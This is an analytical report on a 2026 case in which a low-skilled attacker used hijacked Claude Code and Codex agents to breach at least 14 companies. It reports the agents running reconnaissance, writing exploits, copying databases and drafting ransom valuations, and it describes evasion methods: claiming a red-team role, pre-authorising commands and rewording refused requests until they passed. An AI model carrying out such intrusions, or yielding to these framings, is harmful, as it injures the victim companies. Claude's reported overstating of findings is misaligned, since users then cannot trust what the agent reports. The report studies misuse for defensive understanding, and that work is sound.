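# How an amateur used Claude and Codex agents to break into 14 companies, as reported in June 2026

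## The report and the evidence behind it

OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, published on 16 June 2026, describes how a person with little hacking skill broke into at least 14 companies by leaving most of the technical work to AI agents. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude Code and, to a much smaller extent, OpenAI's Codex. Both programs ran on someone else's server and saved logs of more than 1,000 sessions there, which are the main evidence for the case.

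The malware analysts of OpenAnalysis Inc. publish research and video tutorials under the name OALABS. Co-founder Sergei Frankoff has worked in security for over a decade, according to NorthSec's speaker page *Sergei Frankoff*, mostly on reverse engineering, or taking finished programs apart to find out what they do. BruCON, another security conference, lists the other co-founder, Sean Wilson, as a reverse engineer with a background in incident response, the work of reconstructing a break-in. Reading an intruder's leftover files is close to their usual work, although the files are normally malware rather than conversations with a language model.

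The case came to them through a friend whose server an intruder had taken over and was using as a staging host, a compromised machine used to attack other organisations and store the stolen data. The friend found the attacker's working directory, downloaded it, cleaned the machine and passed the copy on. Ahmed (2026), in *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts*, supposes that the attacker worked this way to avoid being traced. A victim that checked its records would find the address of an innocent third party.

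Much of the find's value comes from how the attacker set up that server. OALABS found that the attacker had put complete copies of both agents on it (the Claude copy was stolen from a software developer) and operated them remotely, so the records were on a machine whose rightful owner could read them. If the attacker had used the server only as a proxy for traffic, the attack software and its records would have stayed on the attacker's own computer.

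### Coding agents and the logs they keep

When a chatbot replies with a command, the person has to copy it, run it, read the error message and come back with another question. A coding agent automates these steps. The user types a goal, and the program sends it to a language model with a list of tools the model can use. The model replies with an action, such as a command to run or a file to write. The program carries out the action on the machine and returns the output to the model, which chooses the next action. This repeats until the task is done or the user steps in.

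Developers use these programs to build websites and fix bugs. Intruders can use the same loop, because scanning a network, writing attack code and searching a database also consist of running commands and reading the output. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a wide range of such use. Some attackers use Claude as an engineering assistant while they write malware. Others have it run commands inside victims' networks while a person picks each target, and a few run groups of agents for hours or days with hardly any supervision.

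The model runs in the AI company's data centre, but the agent program runs on the user's machine and keeps each session's history there, partly so that the user can resume old work. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 Cisco Talos study of how attackers use AI, notes that Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini all leave prompt logs on the machines that run them. *Blacklight* (2026), a SpecterOps survey of what such programs leave behind, lists login tokens among the contents of the folders that hold these logs, so anyone who copies a folder may get access to the account as well as its history.

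The session logs that OALABS recovered contain the attacker's prompts, the tools the agent used, the model's written reasoning and any policy violations. A policy violation is logged when the AI company's safeguards block a request for breaking its usage rules. A model can also refuse a request in its own words without a policy violation being logged.

Investigators of an ordinary break-in mostly work from traces left on the victim's machines and have to guess what the intruder wanted and understood. Session logs record the intruder's instructions verbatim, including typos. Such finds are uncommon, but OALABS's is not the only one. Two months earlier, The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) described an attacker's server that had been left open to the internet. Claude Code and another agent program, OpenClaw, ran there and supported an operation that scanned millions of targets and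 broke into more than 900. That operator ran an automated pipeline and sorted the results with some care, whereas the attacker in the OALABS case typed vague requests one at a time.

In many of those requests, the attacker said the work was a red-team exercise. In a real exercise, an organisation authorises people to attack its systems within agreed limits and receives a report on how far they got. The steps, and often the individual commands, are much the same as in a criminal attack. OALABS remarks that in many cases the only difference is "who pays for the report". Permission depends on contracts and people, so an agent with only a prompt and a command line has no good way to confirm it.

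A known vulnerability is a software flaw that is already public, usually with a fix available, but can still be exploited on systems that haven't been updated. It is also called an "N-day", for the number of days since disclosure, as opposed to a "zero-day", which the software's maker has not yet had a chance to fix. According to VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft*, a second-hand account with more operational detail than most, Claude looked up public flaws that matched the services it found and wrote tools to exploit them. This is much easier than discovering a new flaw, because the public description shows where to look. It has still required programming skill, though with agents like Claude it may no longer.

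### The analysis and the dates

The researchers had more logs than they could comfortably read, so they had Claude write a program, ASF Triage, to help them. They found it ironic to use Claude for this, and say its safeguards blocked them several times while they were building the program. They used it to put all the sessions in chronological order, which let them see where a developer's ordinary work stopped and the attacker's began. Besides the logs, the working directory held tools the agents had written and other files documenting the intrusions, so the count of at least 14 companies is based on more than the session logs.

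A language model wrote the sorting tool, which is a minor concern. Ordering sessions by timestamp is mechanical and easy to check. Picking out the important sessions from a thousand is harder, and if a tool missed some, the omissions would not be obvious.

OALABS uses "more than 1,000" both for everything it collected and for the attacker's sessions, although the stolen Claude folder also contained the developer's own earlier sessions. There may have been few of those, but any per-session rate based on this figure, such as how often safeguards were triggered, is only approximate.

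The case became public in June 2026. The server's owner approached the researchers that same month, since they write that it happened "earlier this month". The attacker's recorded activity is older. Somebody broke into the developer's machine on 2 February 2026, and on 16 February the attacker copied its entire contents to another server. OALABS could date these events because Claude took part in the compromise and logged it. The folder also contains sessions from months earlier, but they come from the developer's web-design projects and don't show when the attacks began.

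The first known activity came at least four months before publication, and press stories from as late as August describe events that go back to the winter. The models named in the logs, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, also date from that period. According to the researchers, they were already at least one generation behind the best available at the time of writing.

### How far the evidence can carry the story

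The logs are very strong evidence of what the attacker typed and what the agents ran, because the programs wrote them automatically, at the time, and for a purpose unrelated to any investigation. An entry that pairs a command with the output from a victim's machine is hard to dispute.

The agents' records are weaker as evidence that the break-ins succeeded. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) says that Claude drafted a report on each target it got into, with a dollar estimate of what the data might sell for. Such reports can be wrong. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which attackers had used Claude Code, and its *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* states that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". An agent's claim that it has broken in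 therefore needs support from the raw output or from stolen files. The researchers had the raw material and could check, but outsiders have to trust that they did. The reasoning a model writes before acting also calls for caution, because it may leave out part of what led to the action.

Someone could, in principle, have tampered with the logs. *Lab Notes* (2026), a security blog's study of Claude Code session logs as evidence, points out that only ordinary file permissions protect them, so anyone who controls the machine can edit or delete them without leaving a trace in the log. Fabrication seems unlikely here, because the attacker had no evident reason to invent a thousand incriminating sessions, some of which contain the attacker's own personal details. Deletion is more plausible, and it would mean that the logs understate what happened. The owner's clean-up may have had a similar effect,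 because it probably removed whatever was outside the working directory.

Some of the story is interpretation. It is reasonable to infer that one person typed all the attacker's prompts, though the report's title uses the plural "Hackers" while its text refers to a single attacker. The researchers also judged that this person lacked skill, based on the wording of the prompts and on careless mistakes. But a competent person in a hurry might type short, sloppy instructions too, if the program can cope with them.

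Other researchers could test these readings if they had the logs. *How a Non-Expert Hacker Compromised 14 Companies Using Claude and Codex*, a June 2026 article on the news site it-daily, uses "full session logs" to mean the logs the attacker left on the server. OALABS likewise claims only to have recovered the full set, not to have published it. Captions in HEAL Security's *Hackers Using Claude and OpenAI's Codex for Exploitation, and Data Exfiltration Activities*, a reposted news article, credit several pictures to the researchers' site, which suggests that the original report showed selected excerpts as images. There is no sign that the whole collection has been released publicly. There are decent reasons to withhold it, since the files would expose victims, working passwords and the developer's private projects. But without a release, the team that chose the excerpts is also the only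 one publicly known to have read the full logs.

In an editor's note signed "Sergei", OALABS argues that models should not be made to refuse more security work, because false alarms already get in the way of legitimate professionals. Frankoff says openly that he is one of those professionals. This opinion gives no reason to doubt the transcripts, but it might have affected which moments the report highlights and how hopeless it seems to tell legitimate testers from attackers.

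Independent researchers disputed Anthropic's disclosure of November 2025, according to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), because Anthropic had released no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, that let outsiders look for the same attack in their own records. Anthropic, which sold the model, was also the only source for the account. OALABS is a third party and has the attacker's own files, which is a better starting point, although nobody else has publicly examined them.

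The press coverage does not fill that gap. Help Net Security published a full and careful summary the day after publication, based on quotations from the researchers. TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* followed on 22 June and credited Help Net Security. Neither includes a comment from Anthropic, OpenAI or a victim. The articles all took the figures of 14 companies and 1,000 sessions from the same source, so their agreement is not further evidence for them. Retelling has also introduced mistakes. Kashif (2026) writes in *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* that the attacker copied "their own instance of Claude" onto other people's servers, but the researchers had found that the instance belonged to a developer.

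A brief search of the web and the news found no statement about the case from Anthropic, OpenAI, any of the victims or a police force, though one may exist. The most likely place for one is Anthropic's threat report of September 2026, which covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, but none of the cases in its section on cyber operations matches this one. One case could be mistaken for it because it also involves a lone attacker who got into "at least 14" organisations, but that attacker was a French-speaking political activist who targeted European parties, media and think-tanks. The absence of the OALABS case means little by itself, because Anthropic presents its cases as only the most notable ones. Both AI companies could probably confirm or refute much of the account if they still have the records, since the attacker's prompts went through their servers.

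The available independent evidence supports only the general pattern. Cisco's Talos group collected AI logs that a number of hackers had accidentally exposed online. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that, in these logs, hackers of all skill levels used mostly closed commercial models to develop attacks and easily got around the safeguards. This makes OALABS's account more believable but does not confirm any of the 14 breaches.

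## The stolen Claude installations and the attacker's mistakes

The Claude Code installation on the friend's server had belonged to a software developer. According to OALABS, the developer kept it on a machine at the hosting company Hetzner and used it remotely for website design and other harmless projects. An intruder got into that machine on 2 February 2026. On 16 February, the attacker copied the entire server, including Claude, to a machine at another hosting company, Vultr.

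OALABS describes the Vultr machine as "attacker-controlled", which could mean that the attacker rented it or had hijacked it. The difference matters to an investigator because a rented server has a customer account with a payment method and login history, while a hijacked one only leads to another victim. The machine may even have been the friend's server. If not, the installation must have been copied again to get there. That would fit the attacker's habits, since HEAL Security's reposted article says that the attacker repeatedly cloned whole installations onto other people's servers. Some of those copies may still be there without the owners' knowledge.

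### How the dates gave the theft away

The researchers noticed early on that nobody had installed Claude on the friend's server in the usual way. A fresh installation creates its folders on the day it runs and starts with an empty history, but this one had files dating from months before the break-in, along with sessions and other leftovers from equally old projects.

File dates alone are not strong evidence, because anyone who controls a machine can change them and some ways of copying give every file a new date. But such copying makes files look newer, and these looked too old. The old projects also needed explaining, since an attacker would have had no reason to invent months of somebody's web-design work.

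Putting the sessions in chronological order then showed the change of user. Claude had logged the break-in itself, and the researchers add that the developer and the attacker were using the same Claude instance. This probably means that the attacker ran the developer's Claude on the developer's own server for up to two weeks, while the developer may have kept building websites with it. The order of the sessions can't show who typed what during that period, so the researchers would have had to go by content. That is easy when one person is adjusting a page layout and the other is attacking a company, but harder for a short question about a server setting. The problem mostly disappears after 16 February. Any new work by the developer would have stayed on the original server, so later sessions in the copy should be the attacker's.

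It is slightly odd that such old sessions survived at all. Anthropic's documentation says that Claude Code keeps session transcripts on the user's machine for 30 days by default. With that setting, a folder copied in mid-February should have contained nothing from before mid-January, and the February sessions should have gone by the time the friend found the folder in June. There are several dull explanations:

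- The developer may have chosen a longer period, which the program allows.
- Copying may have given the files new dates, so that the program treated old sessions as recent.
- The program tidies only its own working folder, so sessions inside an archive or an unused copy would stay where they were.
- The documentation describes the current program, and the version in use last winter may have behaved differently.

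None of these undermines the February dates, but the automatic deletion may have removed some sessions before anyone recovered the folder.

### What comes with a copied installation

Anyone can download Claude Code, so the valuable part of a stolen installation is the login. When a user signs in, the AI company's server issues tokens, long strings of characters that the program sends with its requests in place of a password. The server accepts a valid token from anyone who sends it. An access token expires after a while, but the program also holds a refresh token, which it can exchange for a new access token. SpecterOps points out that someone who has copied both may be able to keep using the account after the original access token expires, without the password.

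How easy the tokens are to copy depends on the operating system. On a Mac, Claude Code normally stores them in the system's encrypted keychain. On Linux it writes them to an unencrypted file in the same folder as its other data, as SecretSpec's *Claude Code Stores OAuth Tokens in Plaintext* found by inspecting a recent version. The file's permissions keep out other users of the machine, but not an intruder who has taken over the owner's account or the whole server. Most rented web servers run Linux, so the developer's login was probably in a readable file, and copying the server would have copied the login too.

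The history was copied in the same way. Anthropic warns in its documentation that anything that passes through a Claude Code tool is saved in the transcript, including file contents, command output and pasted text. A web developer's transcripts could easily contain database passwords, clients' names and unpublished code. SpecterOps considers session files the most useful thing to steal from such a folder after the login material, because they show what the owner was working on and which other systems they could reach. So besides losing computing time, the developer had private work exposed, and every later copy of the installation exposed it again, eventually to the friend and the researchers.

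The attacker's working directory also contained Claude installations stolen from other victims, packed into compressed archives. Help Net Security reports that the researchers took these as a sign that the attacker routinely hijacked and reused other people's agents. The archives are good evidence of repeated theft but weaker evidence of repeated use, because the attacker might have kept them as spares in case a login stopped working, to search for passwords, or just as part of a larger haul. The attacker copied at least one entire server, and doing that collects any coding agents on it, even if the attacker wasn't looking for them. Sessions in the archived copies that were clearly the attacker's would show that the attacker had used them. The press accounts don't mention any such sessions or give the number of stolen installations.

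### Who paid, and who noticed

It is not publicly known whose accounts paid for the attacker's sessions. The developer's account is the obvious guess, since the login is the main reason to take an installation instead of downloading one. An installation is not permanently tied to one account, so the attacker could also have signed in with a personal account, or one taken from another victim, and kept the copied server because everything on it already worked. More than one account may have been used over the months. If the account had a fixed-price subscription, the attacker's heavy use would have consumed part of the owner's allowance without adding to the bill. An owner who paid by the amount used could have received a large invoice for the attacks.

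It is also not known whether the developer noticed anything. Between 2 and 16 February, unfamiliar sessions may have appeared among the website projects on the developer's own server. After that the attacker could work on the copy, and the only signs would have been in the account, such as an allowance that ran out early or an unexpected charge. Many people would blame either on their own heavy use. A victim who did notice might have changed the password or signed out everywhere, and the spare installations would then have been useful to the attacker. This is speculation, but Anthropic could check much of it by comparing the network addresses each account was used from.

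If the attacker used a stolen login, the AI company's records connect the break-ins to an innocent customer. Blocking that customer's account for hacking would have punished one of the victims, and might not have stopped the attacker for long.

### Leaving the record with someone else

The agents ran on the friend's server, so the friend could copy their session logs without special skill or a legal order. A machine's administrator can normally read every file on it, and Claude Code saves its transcripts as plain text.

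The attacker made this much worse by cloning the whole folder instead of moving only the attack tools. Each copy carried everything in the folder up to the date it was made, including sessions unrelated to the server it landed on. A personal task could therefore turn up on a stranger's machine months later, next to the plans for a break-in. VPNCentral also reports that the attacker copied complete agent folders, including their histories, between servers and that the logs contained personal material.

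flyingpenguin's *Mythos Buster*, a blog post highly critical of AI companies' safeguards, argues that someone running an openly available model on local hardware "leaves nothing", whereas this attacker left a thousand logs by using a commercial service. This mixes up two records. A local model would avoid the one held by the AI company, but the friend found the other, which the agent program had written to the server's disk. An open model running inside a similar program on the same borrowed server could have left much the same trail, so for the record that exposed this attacker, where the agent ran mattered more than which model it used.

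### Who the attacker might be

The researchers believe the attacker is a young man based in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia. Help Net Security presents this as a belief, while Kashif and flyingpenguin state the location as fact. The researchers are probably right about the city, but they have less evidence of who the attacker is, and some clues are much stronger than others.

Most revealingly, the attacker asked Claude to help edit a résumé that contained a full name, a location, an education history and a LinkedIn profile. HEAL Security's article also mentions job applications. The description of the attacker as "young" presumably comes from the education history. The résumé is probably the attacker's own, because people mostly edit their own résumés and someone who also writes job applications is probably looking for a job.

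The résumé may not be the attacker's own. People help friends with résumés, and some do it for money. Criminals apply for jobs under false names, using real people's details. This attacker also stole files in bulk, and such files often include résumés. A matching LinkedIn profile makes it likely that the person exists, but doesn't prove that this person typed the prompts. More than one person had used the installation, so the researchers would also have to rule out the developer and anyone else with access. They could do much of that by checking the activity just before and after the résumé session. If the same run of work moved from an intrusion to a job application and back, a second user would be unlikely.

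Accounts differ slightly on when the attacker edited the résumé. Kashif puts it before the "hacking spree", and flyingpenguin says it happened on a compromised server. Both could be true if the editing came before the attacks on companies. But if the attacker used the developer's stolen installation, the hacking had already begun, because getting it meant breaking into the developer's machine. Editing the résumé between break-ins would mean the attacker gave no thought to the logs, but an attacker who did it before planning any crimes was just unlucky to have kept the file.

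The other strong clue is a home internet address. At some point the attacker suspected that an outsider had got into one of the attacker's own hosts, and asked an agent to investigate. The agent may have been Codex, since HEAL Security's article says the attacker used it for this kind of check. While they were going through the incoming connections, the attacker confirmed that one address belonged to the attacker's home. The admission is believable because a person trying to find an intruder needs to tell the agent which connections are harmless, and lying about that would spoil the search. It should also be possible to check, because if the address was the attacker's, the server's connection records should show logins from it around the times when someone was typing prompts.

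An internet address does not identify a person by itself. Public databases usually get the country right but are less reliable about the city. Only the internet provider can say which customer had an address at a given moment, because many providers put a large number of customers behind one address and some reassign addresses often. Even the provider can identify only the subscriber, who may share the connection with a family or a building. The address would be most useful as evidence if it led to the same city as the résumé, because the two clues arose in different ways and a borrowed résumé would be unlikely to match by chance. Help Net Security says the researchers also relied on "other corroborating evidence", but does not describe it.

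The attacker's working hours add little evidence of their location. According to flyingpenguin, the activity "mapped cleanly to Addis Ababa business hours", but the post gives no times. Even a perfect match would fit Nairobi, Istanbul or Moscow equally well, since they keep the same time. It would also fit someone who starts early in western Europe, an hour or two behind.

Such hours would count against some places. For example, a 09:00 to 17:00 working day in Addis Ababa is 22:00 to 06:00 in Los Angeles in winter. Even this assumes that the match is based on when a person was typing. An agent can keep working long after its last instruction, and the folder also contained the developer's sessions, so only the times of the attacker's own prompts are informative. The change to summer time might provide a slightly better test. Most of Europe moved its clocks forward on 29 March 2026, but Ethiopia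 does not change its clocks. If the sessions continue well past that date, a European's routine should shift an hour earlier in UTC, while an Ethiopian's should stay the same. The test could not separate Addis Ababa from Moscow, Istanbul or Nairobi, because Russia, Turkey and Kenya don't change their clocks either.

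## What the attacker asked for and what the agents did

The attacker used Claude for nearly all the hacking. The attacker typed a target and a goal in a few words, and Claude worked out the steps, ran the commands and read the results. It carried out whole intrusions this way, from the first look at a company's machines to a written report on what was stolen.

The table below combines details from Help Net Security, VPNCentral and HEAL Security into a typical intrusion, because no press account describes every stage of an intrusion at a single company. The actual intrusions probably skipped some stages and repeated others.

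| Stage | What the attacker supplied | What Claude supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Address ranges, domain names and searches of a public index of internet-connected machines | Nothing that the accounts mention |
| Surveying exposed services | A short instruction to look the target over | The choice of what to check, the commands and a reading of the replies |
| Finding a known vulnerability | Sometimes a push in that direction | Research on published flaws that matched the services |
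| Writing code to use it | Little or nothing | Attack code for the published flaw |
| Confirming access | Blanket permission to run commands, and sometimes passwords | The attempt itself and a check that it had worked |
| Collecting credentials and data | An instruction to go further, and a server to store the results on | Searches for passwords and keys, a review of the databases and copies of them |
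| Writing the report | Questions about what the data was worth | An account of the break-in, the data and its possible value |

### From an address to a copied database

According to HEAL Security's article, the searches were written for Shodan, a public search engine that scans the internet and records which programs answer at each address. A user can search for every machine that runs a certain product, and so pick targets and do some of the surveying in one step. This suggests that the attacker was often looking for any company with a weak spot, although the domain names may reflect more deliberate choices. It is unclear who wrote the searches. A beginner could copy Shodan's search syntax from a guide or get it from Claude.

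A company's servers run programs, such as websites, mail systems and remote logins, that wait for outside connections. Each program replies in a recognisable way, and many replies include the program's name and version. According to HEAL Security, Claude collected these replies with basic command-line tools that most Linux systems already have, so the attacker didn't need specialised hacking software. The work is easy but there is a lot of it, because a range can hold hundreds of addresses and most of the programs that reply are of no use to an intruder.

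Once it had a program's name and version, Claude could look up published flaws. Several of the flaws HEAL Security lists had been public for more than two years, with working attack code available online. Help Net Security writes that the attacker used the agent to "build custom exploits", which could mean anything from writing new code based on a written description to making small changes to somebody else's program. Even small changes can be too hard for a beginner. Published attack code often fails on the first try because the target has a different version or configuration, and only someone who understands the code can make sense of the error message. An agent can read the error, edit the code and run it again.

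Some of the listed flaws can only turn a limited account on a machine into full control of it. Where Claude used one of these, it must have got into the machine some other way first.

Some break-ins may not have needed a software flaw. VPNCentral includes credentials among the things the attacker provided, and a picture caption in HEAL Security's article mentions weak passwords. The passwords could have come from lists that criminals trade or from earlier victims, since Claude collected passwords wherever it got in. An intruder with a working password can log in without researching flaws or writing attack code. The press does not report how many of the 14 companies the attacker entered this way. If it was most of them, Claude's ability to write attack code mattered less than the coverage implies.

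HEAL Security says that after Claude confirmed it had gained access, the attacker pushed it to continue. So at least some of the time, a person apparently made a decision after the break-in and before the theft.

Claude then searched for passwords and API keys, the strings programs use to identify themselves to other services. It listed what the databases contained and copied whole production databases, the live ones a business runs on, to the staging host, where it could go through them without staying connected to the victim. It also profiled users, looked at the addresses administrators connected from and mapped possible routes to other systems. Much of this could lead to further targets, since an administrator's address, for example, may belong to a machine that can reach the rest of the network.

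### How little the prompts contained

Two of the published prompts are "recon this" and "get a shell". "Recon" is short for reconnaissance, so the first is a request to find out what a target is running. A shell is a command line, so the second is a request for control of the target machine. Neither prompt specifies a method, so Claude had to choose which services to check, which flaws to try and when to give up.

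Such prompts can work because most simple intrusions follow the same standard steps. Security courses, testing guides and researchers' write-ups describe these steps in detail, and language models train on a lot of this text. A model can produce the usual steps from a two-word request, much as it can build a login page from a one-line request.

The quoted examples make the attacker's input look a little less detailed than it was. According to HEAL Security, the attacker first gave Claude a lasting role as an authorised tester, then supplied the addresses. The model can also see what came earlier in a session, including previous instructions and the output of its commands. After a page of such context, "Recon this" is a fairly clear request, though it would mean almost nothing in an empty session.

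The quoted prompts are also selected examples. The researchers told Help Net Security that the attacker supplied only vague prompts "in many cases", so other prompts may have been longer or more exact. Anyone with the logs could quickly measure what share were vague, but none of the press accounts gives a figure.

The attacker also wanted the agent to stop asking questions. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs most commands that could change something, which is awkward for a novice who doesn't understand the commands well enough to judge them. In one prompt that HEAL Security quotes, the attacker gave the agent three targets, authorised every command in advance and told it not to ask.

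A sentence like that can stop the model from pausing to ask questions, but it can't switch off the program's approval step, which depends on settings outside the conversation. So the attacker must have either changed those settings or kept approving commands by hand. It's unclear from the press accounts which happened, and the difference considerably affects how much work the attacker did. With approvals off, Claude could have worked through three targets while the attacker slept, but otherwise someone had to be there to approve its commands.

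Other attackers have given agents much fuller instructions. In a data-extortion case that Anthropic reported in August 2025, the attacker gave Claude Code a written guide to preferred methods and disabled its confirmations. The attacker in the OALABS case either had no preferred methods or saw no need to write them down.

Some of the attackers whose prompt logs Cisco Talos collected used AI as a software engineer to write malicious code, which was sometimes very sophisticated. The owner of such code still has to use it against a target. In the OALABS case, Claude also wrote code, but mostly as a step towards something else, and then ran it itself, so the attacker may never have read it.

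### The "PENTEST-REPORT" files

Claude drafted a Markdown file with "PENTEST-REPORT" in its name for each target it got into. "Pentest" is short for penetration test, which is similar to a red-team exercise. According to HEAL Security, the files described the route into the system step by step, the credentials Claude had found, the sensitive data, and ways to make money from the break-in, with estimates in dollars.

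That last part doesn't belong in a genuine penetration-test report, which tells the client how serious each weakness is and how to fix it. None of the accounts mentions repair advice in these files, but there may have been some, because models tend to include the usual sections when they write such reports.

It is also unclear whether the attacker asked for every report. Claude may have written some unasked, because the attacker had called the work a test and a test would normally end with a report. The attacker is more likely to have requested the sections on money. OALABS describes a session in which the attacker asked Claude to estimate how much ransom the stolen information might bring in, and Claude ranked the companies by value.

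The reports were probably useful to the attacker in a few ways:

- They explained the result in ordinary prose. Somebody who couldn't follow the raw output would otherwise have had trouble knowing what Claude had achieved.
- They carried information between sessions. A model doesn't normally remember an earlier session unless the user resumes it or gives it notes to read, and a file with the route and the passwords would let a new session pick up the work.
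- They could have served as a sales description if the attacker had found a buyer for the access.

The second use resembles one in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Those attackers also had Claude document the attack, including the stolen credentials and the systems it had analysed, and Anthropic thought the files would help plan the next stage.

These files give investigators a convenient summary of each break-in, but they cover only the targets that Claude counted as successes. Failed attempts would leave traces in the session logs and perhaps in abandoned scripts.

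### What the attacker used Codex for

Codex had a much smaller part, and most of its work did not touch the victims' systems. VPNCentral and HEAL Security describe three kinds of task. The attacker asked Codex how criminals sell access to companies, who the access brokers are and how they make money. Codex reviewed reports, presumably including some of Claude's, though neither source describes the reviews. It also helped check the attacker's own machines for suspicious processes and incoming connections.

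The first task is close to what a search engine or a chatbot could do. Security companies publish a lot about access brokers, and a defender might ask the same questions. The third is ordinary system administration, except that the person doing it was an attacker worried about other intruders. The attacker needed help because an unfamiliar process on a busy server can be anything from a routine update to a sign of another intruder.

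VPNCentral reports that Codex refused the attacker's requests to scan live targets without authorisation, navigate the dark web and print an API key. HEAL Security also reports that Codex tended to refuse direct hacking tasks more than Claude did. The attacker may therefore have divided the work partly by trial and error, giving each agent the jobs it would accept.

The attacker had several stolen copies of Claude and may also have favored it out of habit, because a working login was easier to get, or because its results were better. The accounts don't say where the Codex installation came from or how many of the 1,000 sessions belonged to it. If a weekly count showed that Codex sessions fell soon after the refusals, that would suggest the refusals put the attacker off. If the count stayed low but steady, it would look more like a deliberate choice to use Codex for occasional tasks.

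The "AI agents" in the headlines were therefore mostly Claude. The case is some evidence of how far Claude Opus 4.5 could take an intrusion for a user like this. It is much weaker evidence of how well GPT-5.2-Codex would have done, because a refusal doesn't show what a model could do if it agreed.

### The attacker's share

TechRadar's headline says that the agents "did all the legwork". That is about right if legwork means the tedious work of looking things up, trying them and searching through the results. Kashif goes further and puts "hacker" in quotation marks, on the grounds that the agents did all the hacking without much input from the user. Kashif also writes that Claude provided all the code. This is plausible, since the researchers describe many tools that language models wrote, and none of the accounts mentions any code by the attacker.

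But as far as anyone has reported, the attacker, not the agents, supplied the targets, by giving Claude the companies' addresses or at least a search that led to them. The attacker sometimes supplied passwords as well. In at least some cases, the attacker also decided what Claude should do after getting into a server. Claude could reasonably have left, copied everything, looked for a way deeper into the company or moved on to the next address, and the attacker told it to keep going.

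The agents needed servers to run on and space to store whole databases. The attacker got both by taking over other people's servers and copying agent installations onto them. Claude's logs of the February break-in show that Claude also helped with some of this, but the attacker was the one who wanted a new base.

The attacker's persistence is harder to assess. The researchers say that when a safeguard blocked a request, the attacker reworded it and tried again, and that this usually worked. That is good evidence of persistence after refusals, but there is less evidence about technical failures. An agent retries failed commands by itself, so the attacker may not have noticed most of them. But an agent also sometimes stops and reports that a target looks secure. Telling it to try again would have made a real difference to the outcome, but the press accounts don't describe how the attacker responded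 in such cases.

The number of sessions suggests that the attacker was busy, since somebody normally has to type a prompt to start one. If the attacker was active from 2 February until the beginning of June, more than 1,000 sessions would average over eight a day. This figure is rough because the period is a guess, the total may include the developer's own sessions, copied folders may contain duplicates, and an agent that splits a job among helper agents can create extra logs. Even half as many sessions would mean that the attacker started several a day for four months.

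For comparison, Anthropic did estimate how the work was split between AI and people in the espionage campaign it disclosed. It said that AI had performed 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six critical decision points in each campaign. Those attackers had built a framework that fed Claude tasks and used the results, which took more engineering beforehand but less typing later. The attacker in the OALABS case seems to have had no such system, and had to keep telling Claude what to do next, even if only two words at a time.

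Nobody has published a similar percentage for the 14 companies, and any figure would depend on what is counted. The agents probably ran nearly all of the commands, because the attacker did almost everything through them. Their share of the decisions would be lower. Claude made most of the small decisions, such as which service to look at first, while the attacker chose the victims and the purpose of the attacks. The attacker's choices took little technical knowledge or time, but the agents wouldn't have attacked anyone without them.

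### The missing numbers

The biggest gap in the press accounts is how many companies the attacker tried and failed to break into. OALABS counted at least 14 successful break-ins, but the accounts don't give the number of attempts. In the espionage campaign, the attackers went after roughly 30 organisations and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, which gives at least a vague idea of the success rate. If this attacker tried 20 companies, Claude could get into most of its targets, and the worry would be that ordinary defences don't hold up against a novice with an agent. If the attacker tried 2,000, which is possible for someone working from address ranges and Shodan searches, Claude mainly found the few that had left something open. That would also be worrying, because it would mean that a novice can now check a great many companies for weaknesses with little effort.

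The accounts also leave out how often the attacker had to correct Claude. Coding agents make mistakes that a competent user notices, such as repeating an approach that can't work or misreading a command's output. The two-word prompts suggest that the attacker rarely gave detailed corrections. Claude may have seldom needed them, or the attacker may not have recognised the mistakes and so lost some targets that a better operator would have got into. To find out which, someone who knows the techniques would have to read the failed sessions and look for where each went wrong.

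It is also unclear how long each break-in took. VPNCentral lists fast, repeated probing and a shorter gap between finding a flaw and trying to use it as concerns for defenders, but gives no measurements. The original OALABS report has an appendix called "Post Compromise Timeline", but none of the press accounts repeats any durations from it. The session logs should make it possible to calculate the time from the first command against each company to the first stolen file.

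Elapsed time alone would not show how much work the attacker did, because a three-day break-in might have involved ten minutes of typing and a lot of waiting. It would be better to have both the time between the first and last commands and the time the attacker spent giving instructions. The second would be harder to work out, because a log records when a prompt arrived but not how long somebody thought about it.

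Finally, Claude may have overstated its findings in the "PENTEST-REPORT" files, as it had in the espionage campaign. A report could list a password that no longer worked, describe public information as confidential or present a test database of invented customers as the real one. Dollar estimates are even less reliable, since a model can produce one without information about what a buyer would pay.

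An expert would catch some of these errors by looking at the output or trying the password. This attacker was less likely to catch them and may have believed false things about the victims. The press accounts don't include how many of Claude's claims the researchers found to be correct.

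## The victims, the stolen data and the failed bitcoin theft

The names of the 14 companies do not appear to be public, and the press coverage doesn't give their industries, sizes or countries. Naming a company that hadn't yet fixed its security weakness could have led other intruders to it, and the researchers had about two weeks at most to reach all 14 before publication.

It is unclear what the researchers counted as a breach. OALABS writes of tools, files and logs "detailing the breach of at least 14 companies", and the press repeats the number without a definition. The researchers may have counted every company where the attacker ran commands on a machine, or only those from which the attacker copied confidential data. These counts could be quite different, because an intruder can take over a web server and find nothing on it worth copying. Counting the "PENTEST-REPORT" files would be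 an obvious method, but it would presumably have given an exact number. "At least" suggests that some cases were doubtful or that the researchers thought the records were incomplete.

The coverage has no company-by-company list to show that all 14 lost data, though they may have. Some retellings don't mention this gap. TechRadar writes that the attacker broke into 14 organisations and stole sensitive data, and Kashif writes that the attacker accessed data from at least 14 companies. A reader could easily conclude from these accounts that all 14 lost data.

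Victims outside the 14 companies include the friend whose server the attacker used, the web developer and the owners of the other stolen Claude installations. Kashif mentions "various personal servers" separately from the companies. The attacker also targeted the online accounts of one person and that person's family, although Claude refused to help.

### What the attacker took

HEAL Security's article has the fullest list of what Claude copied from the victims' systems:

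- passwords and API keys, including credentials for cloud services
- whole production databases
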